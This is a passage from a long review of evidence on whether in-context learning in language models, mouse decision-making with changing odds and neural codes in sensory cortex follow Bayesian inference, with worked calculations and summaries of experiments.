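Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their martingale test assumes that the order of the tosses carries no information, so the result is evidence only against Bayesian updating under that assumption. Language models learn from text, in which one reported toss may depend on others. For example, people who make up random sequences might switch between heads and tails too often, and a list of tosses might turn into a story or a lesson on probability.

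Suppose a Bayesian thinks each reported toss differs from the last with probability 0.6. After heads, the next report is heads with probability 0.4, and the one after that is heads with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. The average prediction has moved, so this Bayesian fails the martingale test without making any mistake.

A language model's raw next-token probabilities are always coherent in the strict sense, because multiplying them together gives a consistent distribution over continuations of a prompt. The failures show that this distribution does not describe independent tosses of one coin. Such failures are especially likely with long continuations. If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of treating the text as something other than a list of tosses, the chance that it does so at least once is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. Falck and colleagues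 recognised this problem and so relied mainly on short continuations.

Calling the model "a Bayesian about text" explains nothing by itself, because for any consistent distribution one can find a hidden variable that fits it. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the text model in advance. In one candidate model, each report depends only on the one before, with unknown probabilities of switching. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats the independent case as the simplest member of a wider family of this kind. A Bayesian with this model must make the same prediction after HHTHT as after HTHHT, because both sequences start with heads and contain each toss-to-toss transition the same number of times. The forgetful rule with γ = 0.31 instead predicts heads with probability 0.24 after the first and 0.29 after the second.

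Forgetting could be sensible if the model assigns some probability to the coin's bias changing, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. To test this, a researcher could state in the prompt that all the tosses came from one coin and were shuffled. A Bayesian who accepted this would stop giving recent tosses more weight, so a model that kept forgetting at the same rate would be applying a fixed rule. The disregard for stated biases already suggests that models without instruction tuning apply fixed rules, because it is hard to think of a body of text in which the sentence "they land on heads 20% of the time" has almost no bearing on the next toss.

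Networks can learn whether order matters in a task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times. Predictions hardly changed in a task with unrelated trials, but changed in one where each offer depended on the previous answer. A Bayesian model of text predicts this pattern. But these models were trained on data from such experiments, so the result does not settle how a general language model handles coin flips.

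### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to teach language models to update like Bayesians. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues describe the task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which flight the user preferred. The user weighs each feature by one of five values from −1 to 1, and a Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for each possible set of weights.

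Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another on the flights that users actually preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both versions of Gemma-2-9B on new conversations. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant's choice 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the copy trained on users' actual preferences. The original model was near the 33 per cent expected by chance. Neither shuffling the evidence nor making one of the user's five choices random made a significant difference to either fine-tuned copy.

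The comparison favours the first copy, since it trained on the same recommendations that serve as the standard. By the argument for amortised inference, unlimited training on the true choices should also lead to good Bayesian predictions. But the Bayesian's guesses may be easier to learn from because they depend only on the evidence so far, while a true choice early in a conversation depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The first copy's mistakes were also more Bayesian. When it was wrong, it gave an average of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the other copy.

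Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to decode approximate posteriors about the user's preferences from the models' activations. This worked in the middle layers of both fine-tuned copies, though more accurately in the one taught by the Bayesian, and failed in the original model. To test whether the copies used these beliefs, they averaged the activations from conversations in which the user had a strong preference, such as for low prices, and blended this average into the activations of another conversation. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. The copy taught by the Bayesian scored 0.77 and the other 0.52, where chance is about 0.5.

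The edit had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers, because editing a single place had no effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there did nothing. Tsvilodub and colleagues also put the probed beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement from 84 to 86 per cent for the first copy and from 69 to 78 per cent for the second. The first copy therefore uses nearly all of the belief information that the probes can find, while the second leaves some of its information unused.

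This is the best evidence of a state match in a large language model, but the match is approximate, and researchers had trained the model to imitate a Bayesian on one task. It is unclear whether the same holds for other tasks.

### A trace of uncertainty in ordinary models

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for similar states in models without this special training. They had earlier found that small transformers with near-exact posteriors arrange some of their activations along a line ordered by uncertainty. To look for such a line in larger models, they wrote prompts with up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian would be after seeing each set.

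The position along the last layer's main direction of variation correlated with the Bayesian's uncertainty at about 0.65 to 0.80 in four of the five models tested. The correlation was 0.03 in the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses.

A position on this line shows how uncertain the model is but not which label is more likely, so it is less than a posterior. The line could also partly reflect the number of examples, because the Bayesian's uncertainty falls as examples accumulate. Agarwal and colleagues tried to exclude this by shuffling the labels among the words, and the pattern disappeared. But their formula depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling doesn't change. The models seem to have responded to whether each word suited its label, which the formula ignores.

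Agarwal and colleagues found evidence against a causal role for the direction when they removed it from five layers of Pythia-410M. Its correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of that uncertainty changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference, which the model carries out elsewhere.

### Writing the calculation down

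The experiments so far mostly take a model's answer directly from its token probabilities, but current models can also reason in text before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models with and without this reasoning on guessing games and on classifying invented proteins from noisy measurements. Models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

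Potash (2026, *Latent Coherence*) tested a different kind of consistency in seven recent models, all of which reasoned before answering. Suppose a model puts the probability that a news source is careful at 0.7, and the probability that a claim is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then put the overall probability of the claim at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. Claude Opus 5.5's answers differed from the implied probability by an average of 0.12 in log odds, which is the gap between 0.78 and 0.80. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

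The gaps were tiny when the question supplied every number and larger when the model had to turn words such as "usually" into probabilities. Potash also reworded some questions to distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. In every model, larger gaps were associated with less accurate answers. A model of text in which coin tosses depend on one another cannot justify these contradictions, although a model that imitated human writers might reproduce the contradictions in human judgements.

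Reasoning models closely match Bayesian updating in their behaviour, but this does not show that their weights embed a model of the particular problem. If a reasoning model writes out a prior, a likelihood and their product, and its answer really depends on those steps, then its text contains an explicit model of the problem, as the headers did for the wind-tunnel transformers.

When a model answers immediately, the parts of its inference are much harder to separate. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at inferring which of four types a film viewer belonged to, but that this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's ratings. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, stating a coin's bias barely changed the predictions of models without instruction tuning. Tsvilodub and colleagues could partly replace the belief that serves as the prior for the last flight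 recommendation, but they did not try to change the likelihood, which determines how strongly a user's choice counts as evidence.

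## Mice estimating changing odds

In an animal experiment, researchers can set the odds, which they can't do with a language model's training text. They can then let the animal learn the odds and compare its choices and neural activity with an exact calculation. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, trained 139 mice on a task of this kind and recorded activity across their brains. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) uses these recordings to study where the brain represents the mice's expectations and how the mice form them.

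### The task and the ideal observer

On each trial, a striped pattern called a grating appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to move the grating to the centre. The mouse gets water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The grating's contrast varies, and on about one trial in nine it is zero, so the mouse can't see the grating, but one side still counts as correct.

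For the first 90 trials, the grating is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, the trials come in blocks. The grating appears on the right with probability 0.8 in a right block and 0.2 in a left block. Blocks last from 20 to 100 trials, with an average of 51 according to the companion paper, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). The mouse gets no cue when a new block begins.

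The block is a hidden state that the mouse must infer, as in a hidden Markov process, except that the chance of a switch depends on how long the block has lasted. This chance is zero at first, about 2 per cent after 20 trials, and 100 per cent at 100 trials. An ideal observer who knows these rules keeps a probability for every combination of block side and block length. After each trial, the observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using a likelihood of 0.8 for blocks that favour the side where the grating appeared and 0.2 for the others. The observer then allows for the chance of a switch. The resulting probabilities give the prior for the next trial, which is the chance that the grating will appear on the right. The observer also learns from trials with no visible grating, because the reward or noise reveals which side was correct.

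The prior should matter most when the grating is faint. Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the right. If a faint grating favours the left by 2 to 1, the posterior odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of the right. If a clear grating favours the left by 100 to 1, the posterior odds are 25 to 1 in favour of the left, and the prior makes no difference to the choice.

### Close to the ideal score, but slower to adapt

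The mice's choices followed this pattern. Their bias towards the block's favoured side was largest at zero contrast and nearly disappeared at full contrast. A habit of turning the wheel one way would have shifted their choices equally at every contrast.

At zero contrast, the mice were correct 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for a simulated observer with the ideal prior. But this observer chose at random in proportion to its prior, so if the prior for the right was 0.8, it chose the right 80 per cent of the time. Even an observer that knew the current block would score only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent this way, whereas it would score 80 per cent by always choosing the likelier side. The mice therefore came close to an observer that had the ideal prior but did not always choose the likelier side. We cannot tell from their score alone how much accuracy they lost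 through poor beliefs and how much through random choices.

The speed of recovery after a switch is more informative. Findling and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to performance on zero-contrast trials and found a time constant of 4.97 trials for the mice and 2.43 for the simulated observer. Five trials after a switch, about 37 per cent of the initial drop in performance would remain for the mice and about 13 per cent for the observer.

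### Decoding the prior before the grating appears

Findling and colleagues looked for the ideal observer's prior in neural activity from 600 to 100 milliseconds before each grating appeared, when the mouse was holding the wheel still. They fitted a linear decoder to each region's activity and tested it on held-out trials. They could decode the prior in 73 of 242 regions (30 per cent), including the lateral geniculate nucleus and primary visual cortex, which handle early stages of vision, as well as motor areas and frontal areas associated with decisions.

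The signal was often modest. In one session, decoding the prior from 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area, gave an R² of 0.28 after correction for chance. Still, on zero-contrast trials, the mice chose the right side more often when its decoded prior probability was higher.

A probe drifts through the tissue during a session, which gradually changes the recorded activity. The prior also changes gradually, so the two can correlate by chance. To measure this, Findling and colleagues generated 1,000 imaginary sessions for each real one, using the same rules for blocks and gratings. They calculated the ideal prior for each imaginary session and tried to decode it from the real neural activity. The mouse had never seen the imaginary gratings, so any success was due to chance. They counted a real session only if its prior was easier to decode than 95 per cent of the imaginary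 ones.

With so many regions tested, about 12 would still pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance. When the team added optical imaging of the cortex from six more mice and applied a strict correction for the number of regions, 58 regions remained significant.

The neurons might also have reflected posture, since a mouse that expects a grating on the right could lean that way. Video of the paws, nose, whiskers and tongue, together with the wheel's movement, predicted the prior in 65 of 171 sessions. Findling and colleagues subtracted the part these measurements predicted and decoded the remainder from the neurons. Across recordings, decoding accuracy for the remainder correlated with accuracy for the full prior at 0.89. The same check on eye position gave a correlation of 0.80 in the two early visual areas. Posture and gaze therefore explain only part of the signal, although video cannot detect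 every change in muscle tension.

### A prior in one place or in many

The spread of the prior favours the theory that the whole brain works something like a large Bayesian network, in which information travels both from the senses to decision areas and back. Under a rival theory, the brain combines prior and evidence only in decision areas, just before acting, so the prior should be absent from early visual areas. Findling and colleagues also found that the decoded prior in one region often helped to predict the prior in another a moment later, and that these links formed loops more often than expected by chance.

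The prior's spread across brain regions shows that it is not confined to decision areas, but the brain could still calculate it in one place and send copies elsewhere. Predicting one region from another does not show where the prior originates, because a third region could drive both, and the team did not switch any region off.

Other tasks give mixed results. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, varied the size of the reward for each side instead of its probability. They could decode the mice's reward expectations from all three cortical regions they analysed. Information about the current sound, however, was concentrated in auditory cortex, and information about the choice was concentrated in secondary motor cortex. This suggests that the brain spreads information it needs across trials more widely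 than information it needs within a single trial.

### A fading average of choices

A region can carry something close to the ideal prior without the brain having computed it in the ideal way. Findling and colleagues compared several models of how the mice formed their expectations, testing each on sessions left out of the fitting. The best model for most mice in most sessions was a fading average of their own recent choices:

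new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (1 if the last choice was the right side, 0 if the left)

The weight α determines how quickly old choices fade. The median mouse had a decay constant of 5.45 trials, which corresponds to an α of about 0.18.

The following example uses a weight of 0.2. The ideal observer accounts for the two types of block but not for switches between them. Three gratings appear on the right, and the mouse chooses correctly each time. A fourth appears on the left, but the mouse chooses right.

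| Trials so far | Ideal observer | Average of gratings | Average of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one on the right | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| two on the right | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| three on the right | 0.79 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| one on the left, wrong choice | 0.76 | 0.595 | 0.795 |

After three trials, the averages are close to the ideal answer. After ten gratings on the right, however, they would reach 0.95, while the ideal observer can never go above 0.8. After the mistake, the average of choices moves in the wrong direction because it counts only the mouse's choice of the right side and ignores the burst of noise, which signaled that the grating was on the left.

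Real mice showed this flaw. Within a block, they did worse on zero-contrast trials after wrongly choosing the less likely side than after a correct choice. Neither the ideal observer nor a model that averages gratings predicts this difference. The rule lowers performance only slightly, because most choices are correct. In simulations, the mice's decay constant was close to the best one for this rule, and performance was 1.9 per cent below that of the ideal prior.

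The rule simplifies what individual mice do. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) reanalysed behaviour from the same laboratory's task and found that mice use different strategies, which it modelled as switches between internal states.

The models that Findling and colleagues compared differ only in the prior. They all multiply the prior by the likelihood of what the mouse sees, as Bayes' rule requires. In the best model of these mice, the heuristic supplies the prior for this calculation. The comparison does not test whether the mice carry out the calculation, because every model assumes they do.

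### Traces of past choices in the neurons

The neural recordings also support the average of choices, which linear decoders predicted better than they predicted the ideal prior, from both electrodes and imaging. Findling and colleagues could not determine which regions carried this average significantly, because the test would have needed imaginary choices, which they could not generate without an exact model of how each mouse decides. For the ideal prior, the test needed imaginary gratings, which they could generate from the rules of the task. The 30 per cent figure therefore refers to the ideal prior.

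They also used the decoded ideal prior to simulate choices, picking the right-hand side whenever the decoded probability exceeded 0.5. These simulated choices were correct less often after the real mouse had made a mistake. The ideal prior does not have this flaw, so it must have come from the neural activity. The last five or six choices influenced the decoded prior, which rules out a simple memory of the latest choice.

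In another test, which did not require decoding a prior, the team estimated how quickly the influence of past choices faded in individual neurons or image pixels, and compared this with how quickly it faded in the mouse's behaviour in the same session. In sessions where the influence faded faster in the neurons, it also faded faster in behaviour. The relationship disappeared when they repeated the analysis with past gratings instead of past choices.

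### Forgetting as inference about a changing world

A fading average, like a language model's forgetting of old coin tosses, may be sensible if the odds can change. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects* (2008), studied people who had to press a button for each of two symbols. The order was random, but people responded faster when a symbol continued a recent pattern. Yu and Cohen explained this with a Bayesian observer who believes that the odds can change without warning. With probability *a*, the odds stay the same from one trial to the next, and otherwise they take a new random value. If *x* is 1 when an event occurs and 0 when it does not, this observer's prediction *P* changes approximately as follows:

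new *P* = ½ (1 − *a*) + ⅓ *a x* + ⅔ *a P*

The last term gives old observations less weight, because they may date from before a change. People's responses fitted *a* = 0.77, as if they expected a change about once every four trials. Neurons could do this calculation if their activity leaked away at the right rate. This would be a good example of an embedded model, because the expected rate of change would exist only in the leak, with no neuron representing it.

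The mouse rule differs from this formula in two ways. First, it lacks the constant term, which pulls the formula's prediction back towards one half. With *a* = 0.77, an endless run of the same event would raise the formula's prediction only to about 0.76, whereas the mouse rule's prediction would approach certainty. This difference is not serious, because long runs are rare.

The other difference is that Yu and Cohen's observer averages events in the world, while the mice average their own choices. This is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference. A choice can reasonably substitute for an event when the animal doesn't learn the correct answer, but here the reward or noise reveals it on every trial. An observer that counts a known mistake as evidence for the wrong side is not using Bayes' rule with the task's likelihoods, whatever rate of change it assumes.

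*Devaluation of Unchosen Options* (2020) offers a possible justification for some dependence on past choices. It applies Yu and Cohen's model to people choosing between options and finds that the model gradually lowers the value of unchosen options, so past choices matter regardless of reward. This makes sense if the outcome of the other option is unknown. In the mouse task, however, exactly one side is correct on each trial, so the outcome of one choice also reveals the outcome of the other.

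Giving older events exponentially less weight doesn't prove that an animal expects the world to change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024) obtains the same exponential forgetting by assuming that precise beliefs take more mental resources to maintain. Its human participants' predictions fluctuated although the odds stayed fixed. Forgetting could therefore come from the content of a world model or from the resources needed to run it, and the shape of the fading average is compatible with both explanations.

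Mice can also adapt faster than a fading average of their past choices would allow. In a different task with hidden changes of context, described in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, they adjusted on the first trial after a change, before they could have learned from reward. The averaging rule that Findling and colleagues found may therefore be specific to tasks where it works well enough.

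### A network that mixes its two beliefs

Artificial networks trained on the mouse task suggest why an animal might neglect feedback. In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network with 50 units. Its choices were nearly as accurate as those of a Bayesian observer that received the same input. Its activity varied mainly in two dimensions, with one direction corresponding to a belief about the current grating and another to a belief about the block.

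On average, the block belief followed the Bayesian posterior closely, but it fluctuated more from trial to trial. A Bayesian observer updates its block belief only after learning which side was correct. In the network, each observation of the grating shifted both beliefs, and it shifted the belief about the grating about five times as much. Feedback had almost no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because the network was usually correct and because it is difficult to learn to work out the correct side by combining the choice with the feedback.

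The researchers could reproduce the network's behaviour with two units, one for each belief. Each unit updated its belief using the old values of both, so the coupling was part of the mechanism. Their laboratory, the Fiete Lab, later described the network's solution in *Long overdue* (2021) as a simple linear filter over time and not Bayesian, although the original paper had stressed how closely the network's behaviour matched Bayesian baselines. Both descriptions are accurate, because the linear filter produced behaviour close to those baselines.

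### Silencing the average

In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the causal role of such an average in a related task with no grating. After a tone, the mouse turned a wheel in either direction. One direction brought a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 125 to 175 trials. After a swap, the mice took 11.3 trials to choose the better direction half the time, compared with 2.2 for an ideal observer.

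Lebedeva and colleagues described the mice's choices with two fading averages, one of past choices and one of which direction the rewards had favoured. The average of past choices had more than three times as much influence as the other. But an ideal observer model with an added tendency to repeat choices, which is the structure Duleba proposes, fitted equally well, so behaviour could not distinguish between the two models.

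Before the tone, the researchers could decode the average of choices only from the front part of the secondary motor cortex, although they also recorded from orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the hippocampus. This signal was much more localised than the prior in the grating task. The tasks differ enough that the results need not conflict, but the results show that information about past trials is not always widespread.

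The team then used light to silence two regions. Silencing the front of the secondary motor cortex while the mouse was choosing made it less likely to repeat its previous choice. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex after the outcome, on many trials in a row, slowed learning after a swap. The two influences are therefore separate in the brain, but only partly, because silencing the motor region also weakened the effect of past rewards on the current choice.

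### The three tests in mice

The mice's behaviour partly matches that of the ideal observer. They are nearly as accurate and use the prior more when the grating is faint. But they recover from switches half as fast, and their dependence on their own mistakes contradicts the ideal model.

The evidence for a state match is similar. Activity before the grating maps approximately to the ideal prior, and Findling and colleagues could still detect the prior in 43 regions during the first 100 milliseconds after the grating appeared. Of 40 regions that carried information about the grating's side, 25 also carried the prior, so those regions had the information needed to compute a posterior. After a mistake, however, the decoded state changes as an average of choices would, not as Bayes' rule requires.

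The grating task provides only correlational evidence on whether the prior and the likelihood are separable parts. No one has raised a mouse's prior for the right side by stimulating neurons and checked whether its sensitivity to faint gratings stayed the same. Lebedeva and colleagues did intervene, but they partly separated the influence of past choices from reward learning, and neither of these is a prior or a likelihood in the ideal observer's model.

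## Sensory cortex: how neurons could carry probabilities

Findling and colleagues decoded the mice's prior from regions across the brain. Decoding shows that neural activity is correlated with a probability, but it doesn't explain how neurons, which communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes, could carry a probability distribution. Neuroscientists have proposed several codes and tested them mostly in sensory cortex, the parts of the brain's outer layer that process sight, touch and hearing.

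### Two cues to one position

Suppose someone reaches for a cup in dim light. Sight puts the cup 10 cm from the edge of the table, and touch puts it at 15 cm. Both estimates have bell-shaped errors, with a variance of 1 for sight and 4 for touch. If the errors are independent and no position is more likely beforehand, Bayes' rule weights each cue by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

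weight of sight = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 4) = 0.8

Touch gets the remaining 0.2, so the best estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 cm. The precisions add up to 1.25, so the combined variance is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, lower than for either cue alone. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring touch.

People and animals often come close to the best weights in experiments. Staying close to them requires adjusting the weights as conditions change. If the light fades and the variance of sight rises to 16, the correct weights are 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch, with a combined variance of 3.2. With the old weights, the combined variance would be 10.4. The brain therefore needs some record of how reliable each cue currently is, and the proposed codes differ in where they store it.

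### Adding spikes

In *Bayesian Inference with Probabilistic Population Codes* (2006), Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed that the pattern of spikes across a population encodes a whole distribution. Each neuron has a preferred position and fires less, on average, the further the cup is from it. The relation between position and average firing is the neuron's tuning curve, fᵢ(*s*) for neuron *i* and position *s*. If spike counts vary independently and follow a Poisson distribution, and the preferred positions are evenly spread, then

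log likelihood of *s* = sum over neurons of (spikes from neuron *i*) × log fᵢ(*s*) + constant

Each spike adds to the log likelihood, so adding the spike counts of two populations multiplies their likelihoods. If all the tuning curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the likelihood from a single spike has a variance of 16 cm². The likelihood from *n* spikes has a variance of 16 ÷ *n* cm² and is centred on the average preferred position of the neurons that fired.

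| Population | Spikes | Average preferred position | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sight | 16 | 10 cm | 1 |
| touch | 4 | 15 cm | 4 |
| sum of the two | 20 | 11 cm | 0.8 |

A third population gets the correct posterior just by adding the spike counts, although no neuron stores the weights 0.8 and 0.2. If the light fades and the sight population produces one spike instead of 16, the same addition correctly gives 14 cm with a variance of 3.2. A prior could be added in the same way, with a variance of 4 counting as four extra spikes.

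This works only if a change in reliability multiplies every neuron's response by the same factor. Orhan and Ma note in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016) that this probably holds for neurons tuned to the orientation of a line when contrast changes. It does not hold for neurons tuned to the direction of moving dots when more of the dots move at random. Many tasks also require more than addition, and theorists had to design a different set of multiplications and divisions for each task.

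### Wandering among the possibilities

In a sampling code, the activity at any moment represents a single position. The represented position changes over time and is more often at more probable values. For the cup, the represented position *x* would fluctuate around 11 cm and be within 0.9 cm of it about two thirds of the time.

A simple rule can produce this behaviour. Sight pulls *x* towards 10 and touch pulls it towards 15, each in proportion to its precision:

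pull on *x* = (10 − *x*) ÷ 1 + (15 − *x*) ÷ 4 = 13.75 − 1.25*x*

The pull is zero at *x* = 11. With random noise of the right size, *x* follows a bell curve around 11 with a variance of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Without noise, *x* would settle at 11 and the uncertainty would be lost, so the randomness is part of the calculation.

Sampling takes time, because even ten independent samples give an estimate of the variance that is typically off by about 47 per cent. But samples can easily represent links between variables. If each sample includes a position for the cup and a direction for the light, the way these vary together across samples shows how the two beliefs depend on each other. Psychologists have also used sampling to explain errors in people's reasoning.

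Without sensory input, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the theory predicts that spontaneous activity consists of samples from the prior. If the brain's model is accurate, its posteriors over typical inputs should also average to the prior. In the alarm example, the probability of a burglary is 0.374 on the 0.25 per cent of occasions when the alarm sounds and 0.00006 otherwise, which averages to the prior of 0.001. Visual cortex should therefore produce the same mix of patterns spontaneously as it does, on average, while the animal watches natural scenes.

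In 2011, Pietro Berkes and colleagues tested this in awake ferrets of different ages. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, spontaneous activity resembled the average response to natural scenes, and the resemblance increased with age and was specific to such scenes. However, in *Where's the Noise?*, Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015) reproduced key features of spontaneous activity, including its growing similarity to typical responses, in a network that learns but has no randomness. The ferret result may therefore reflect learning in general rather than sampling.

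Neurons' variable responses to a repeated stimulus can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) predicted that this variability directly encodes uncertainty. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021) found support for this in the primary visual cortex of macaques, in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*. But in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that the neurons' average response encodes a feature of the image, while fluctuations in their sensitivity encode uncertainty about that feature. In macaques, these fluctuations tracked uncertainty largely regardless of its source.

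### Four codes compared in rats

Telling the codes apart requires a situation in which they make different predictions. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (Ujfalussy and Orbán, 2022) describes one in the hippocampus, a region outside sensory cortex that is important for navigation. Many neurons there fire when the animal is at a particular place. Six to ten times a second, they also fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path from just behind the animal to somewhere ahead of it. The future is less certain than the present, so uncertainty should increase during each sequence.

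The researchers simulated rats that used each of four codes, then looked for signs of those codes in recordings from four real rats searching for food in a two-metre square arena. The product code is closely related to adding spikes. In the overlap code, each neuron's firing depends on how much its preferred area overlaps with the distribution. The fourth code represents only the most likely path, without uncertainty.

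| Code | Expected late in the sequence | Found in the rats |
|---|---|---|
| product | less total firing | total firing was highest late in the sequence |
| overlap | a wider mix of active neurons | the mix stayed about the same |
| most likely path | error grows faster than the difference between successive paths | the difference grew faster |
| sampling | the difference between successive paths grows faster than the error | the difference grew faster |

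The last result held in all eight recording sessions. Successive paths differed even more than in the main simulations, which would make sense if the hippocampus systematically varied its samples, for example by generating a path to the right after one to the left. That would cover the possibilities in fewer samples.

This is good evidence against the first two codes in this region. The evidence for sampling is less direct, because extra variability from a source missing from the simulations would look the same as sampling. Ujfalussy and Orbán ruled out one such source, a switch between different maps of the arena. Sensory cortex could still use a different code from this region.

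### Uncertainty that predicts a choice

A code for uncertainty matters to an animal only if the uncertainty affects the animal's behavior. In *A Neural Basis of Probabilistic Computation in Visual Cortex* (2020), Edgar Walker and colleagues tested whether it does in monkeys. The monkeys had to assign a tilted pattern to one of two categories. The categories had the same average tilt, but one covered a wider range of tilts than the other.

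The best answer depends on both the estimated tilt and its uncertainty. Suppose the categories have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees. If the error in seeing the tilt has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, an ideal observer chooses the narrow category for estimates within 6.3 degrees of the average. If the error's standard deviation is 10 degrees, the limit widens to 13.4 degrees. An observer who estimates a tilt 10 degrees from the average should therefore choose the wide category in the first case and the narrow category in the second.

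Walker and colleagues decoded a full likelihood function for a stimulus's tilt from activity in monkeys' visual cortex on each trial. This function predicted the monkeys' choices better than the decoded tilt alone did. This held even after they accounted for the actual tilt, so variations in the decoded likelihood that came from the brain rather than the stimulus also helped predict the choices. The result is correlational because they did not alter the uncertainty in the neurons to see whether the choices changed.

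In an earlier experiment, Yang and Shadlen (2007) trained monkeys to choose between two options based on a combination of shapes, each of which was evidence for one option or the other. The activity of neurons in parietal cortex, which lies between the visual and motor areas, reflected the addition and subtraction of this evidence, so the neurons carried something like a net total.

### Networks without a designed code

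Theorists designed the codes described so far and then looked for them in brains. Orhan and Ma instead trained ordinary neural networks on nine tasks from perception research, including combining cues, tracking a moving object and deciding whether two signals have the same cause. The inputs were noisy spike counts whose reliability changed from trial to trial. As feedback, the networks received only the correct answers, not probabilities.

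The networks came close to optimal performance on all nine tasks. In most of them, a rule that ignored changes in reliability did much worse. Good average performance is to be expected after enough training, as with the network trained on coin tosses, so the tests of transfer are more informative. One network was trained on 50 examples in which its two cues were always equally reliable. It then weighted the cues correctly when one was up to five times as strong as the other, with a typical error 10.9 per cent above the optimum. The task itself explains part of this success, because doubling the strength of both cues leaves the correct weights unchanged.

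Orhan and Ma also tested whether the networks encoded the uncertainty of their estimates, even though they only had to output a best estimate. They froze the internal layer of a trained two-cue network and connected it to a new network with a third cue. The third cue's correct weight depends on the uncertainty of the first two. If the third cue has a variance of 0.8, it should get half the weight when the first two have a combined variance of 0.8, but 80 per cent when their combined variance is 3.2. The new network did nearly as well as possible, so the frozen layer must have preserved most of the information about the first two cues' uncertainty.

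In several of Orhan and Ma's tasks, stronger input unexpectedly made fewer internal units active but made those units respond more strongly. Average activity therefore stayed about the same, and the network encoded uncertainty in the proportion of silent units. In one such network, input strength had a correlation of 0.81 with this sparsity and only 0.09 with average activity. In other tasks, the networks encoded uncertainty mainly in average activity. The code also changed when Orhan and Ma changed how the output layer read the internal units. A neuroscientist who looked only for a total spike count that rises with confidence could miss the uncertainty in a network that encodes it through sparsity.

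A monkey that learned a category task like the one in Walker and colleagues' experiment had not reached optimal behaviour. Its choices first fitted a rule in which the category boundary depended on the square of the visual noise, and later one in which it depended on the noise itself. Orhan and Ma's networks tended to go through the same two stages when given the same sequence of trials, so these heuristics may be stages in learning the Bayesian answer rather than a separate process added to it. However, Orhan and Ma had chosen the networks' learning rate to match the monkey's progress, and people learned the task better than the networks did.

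### The "as if" objection

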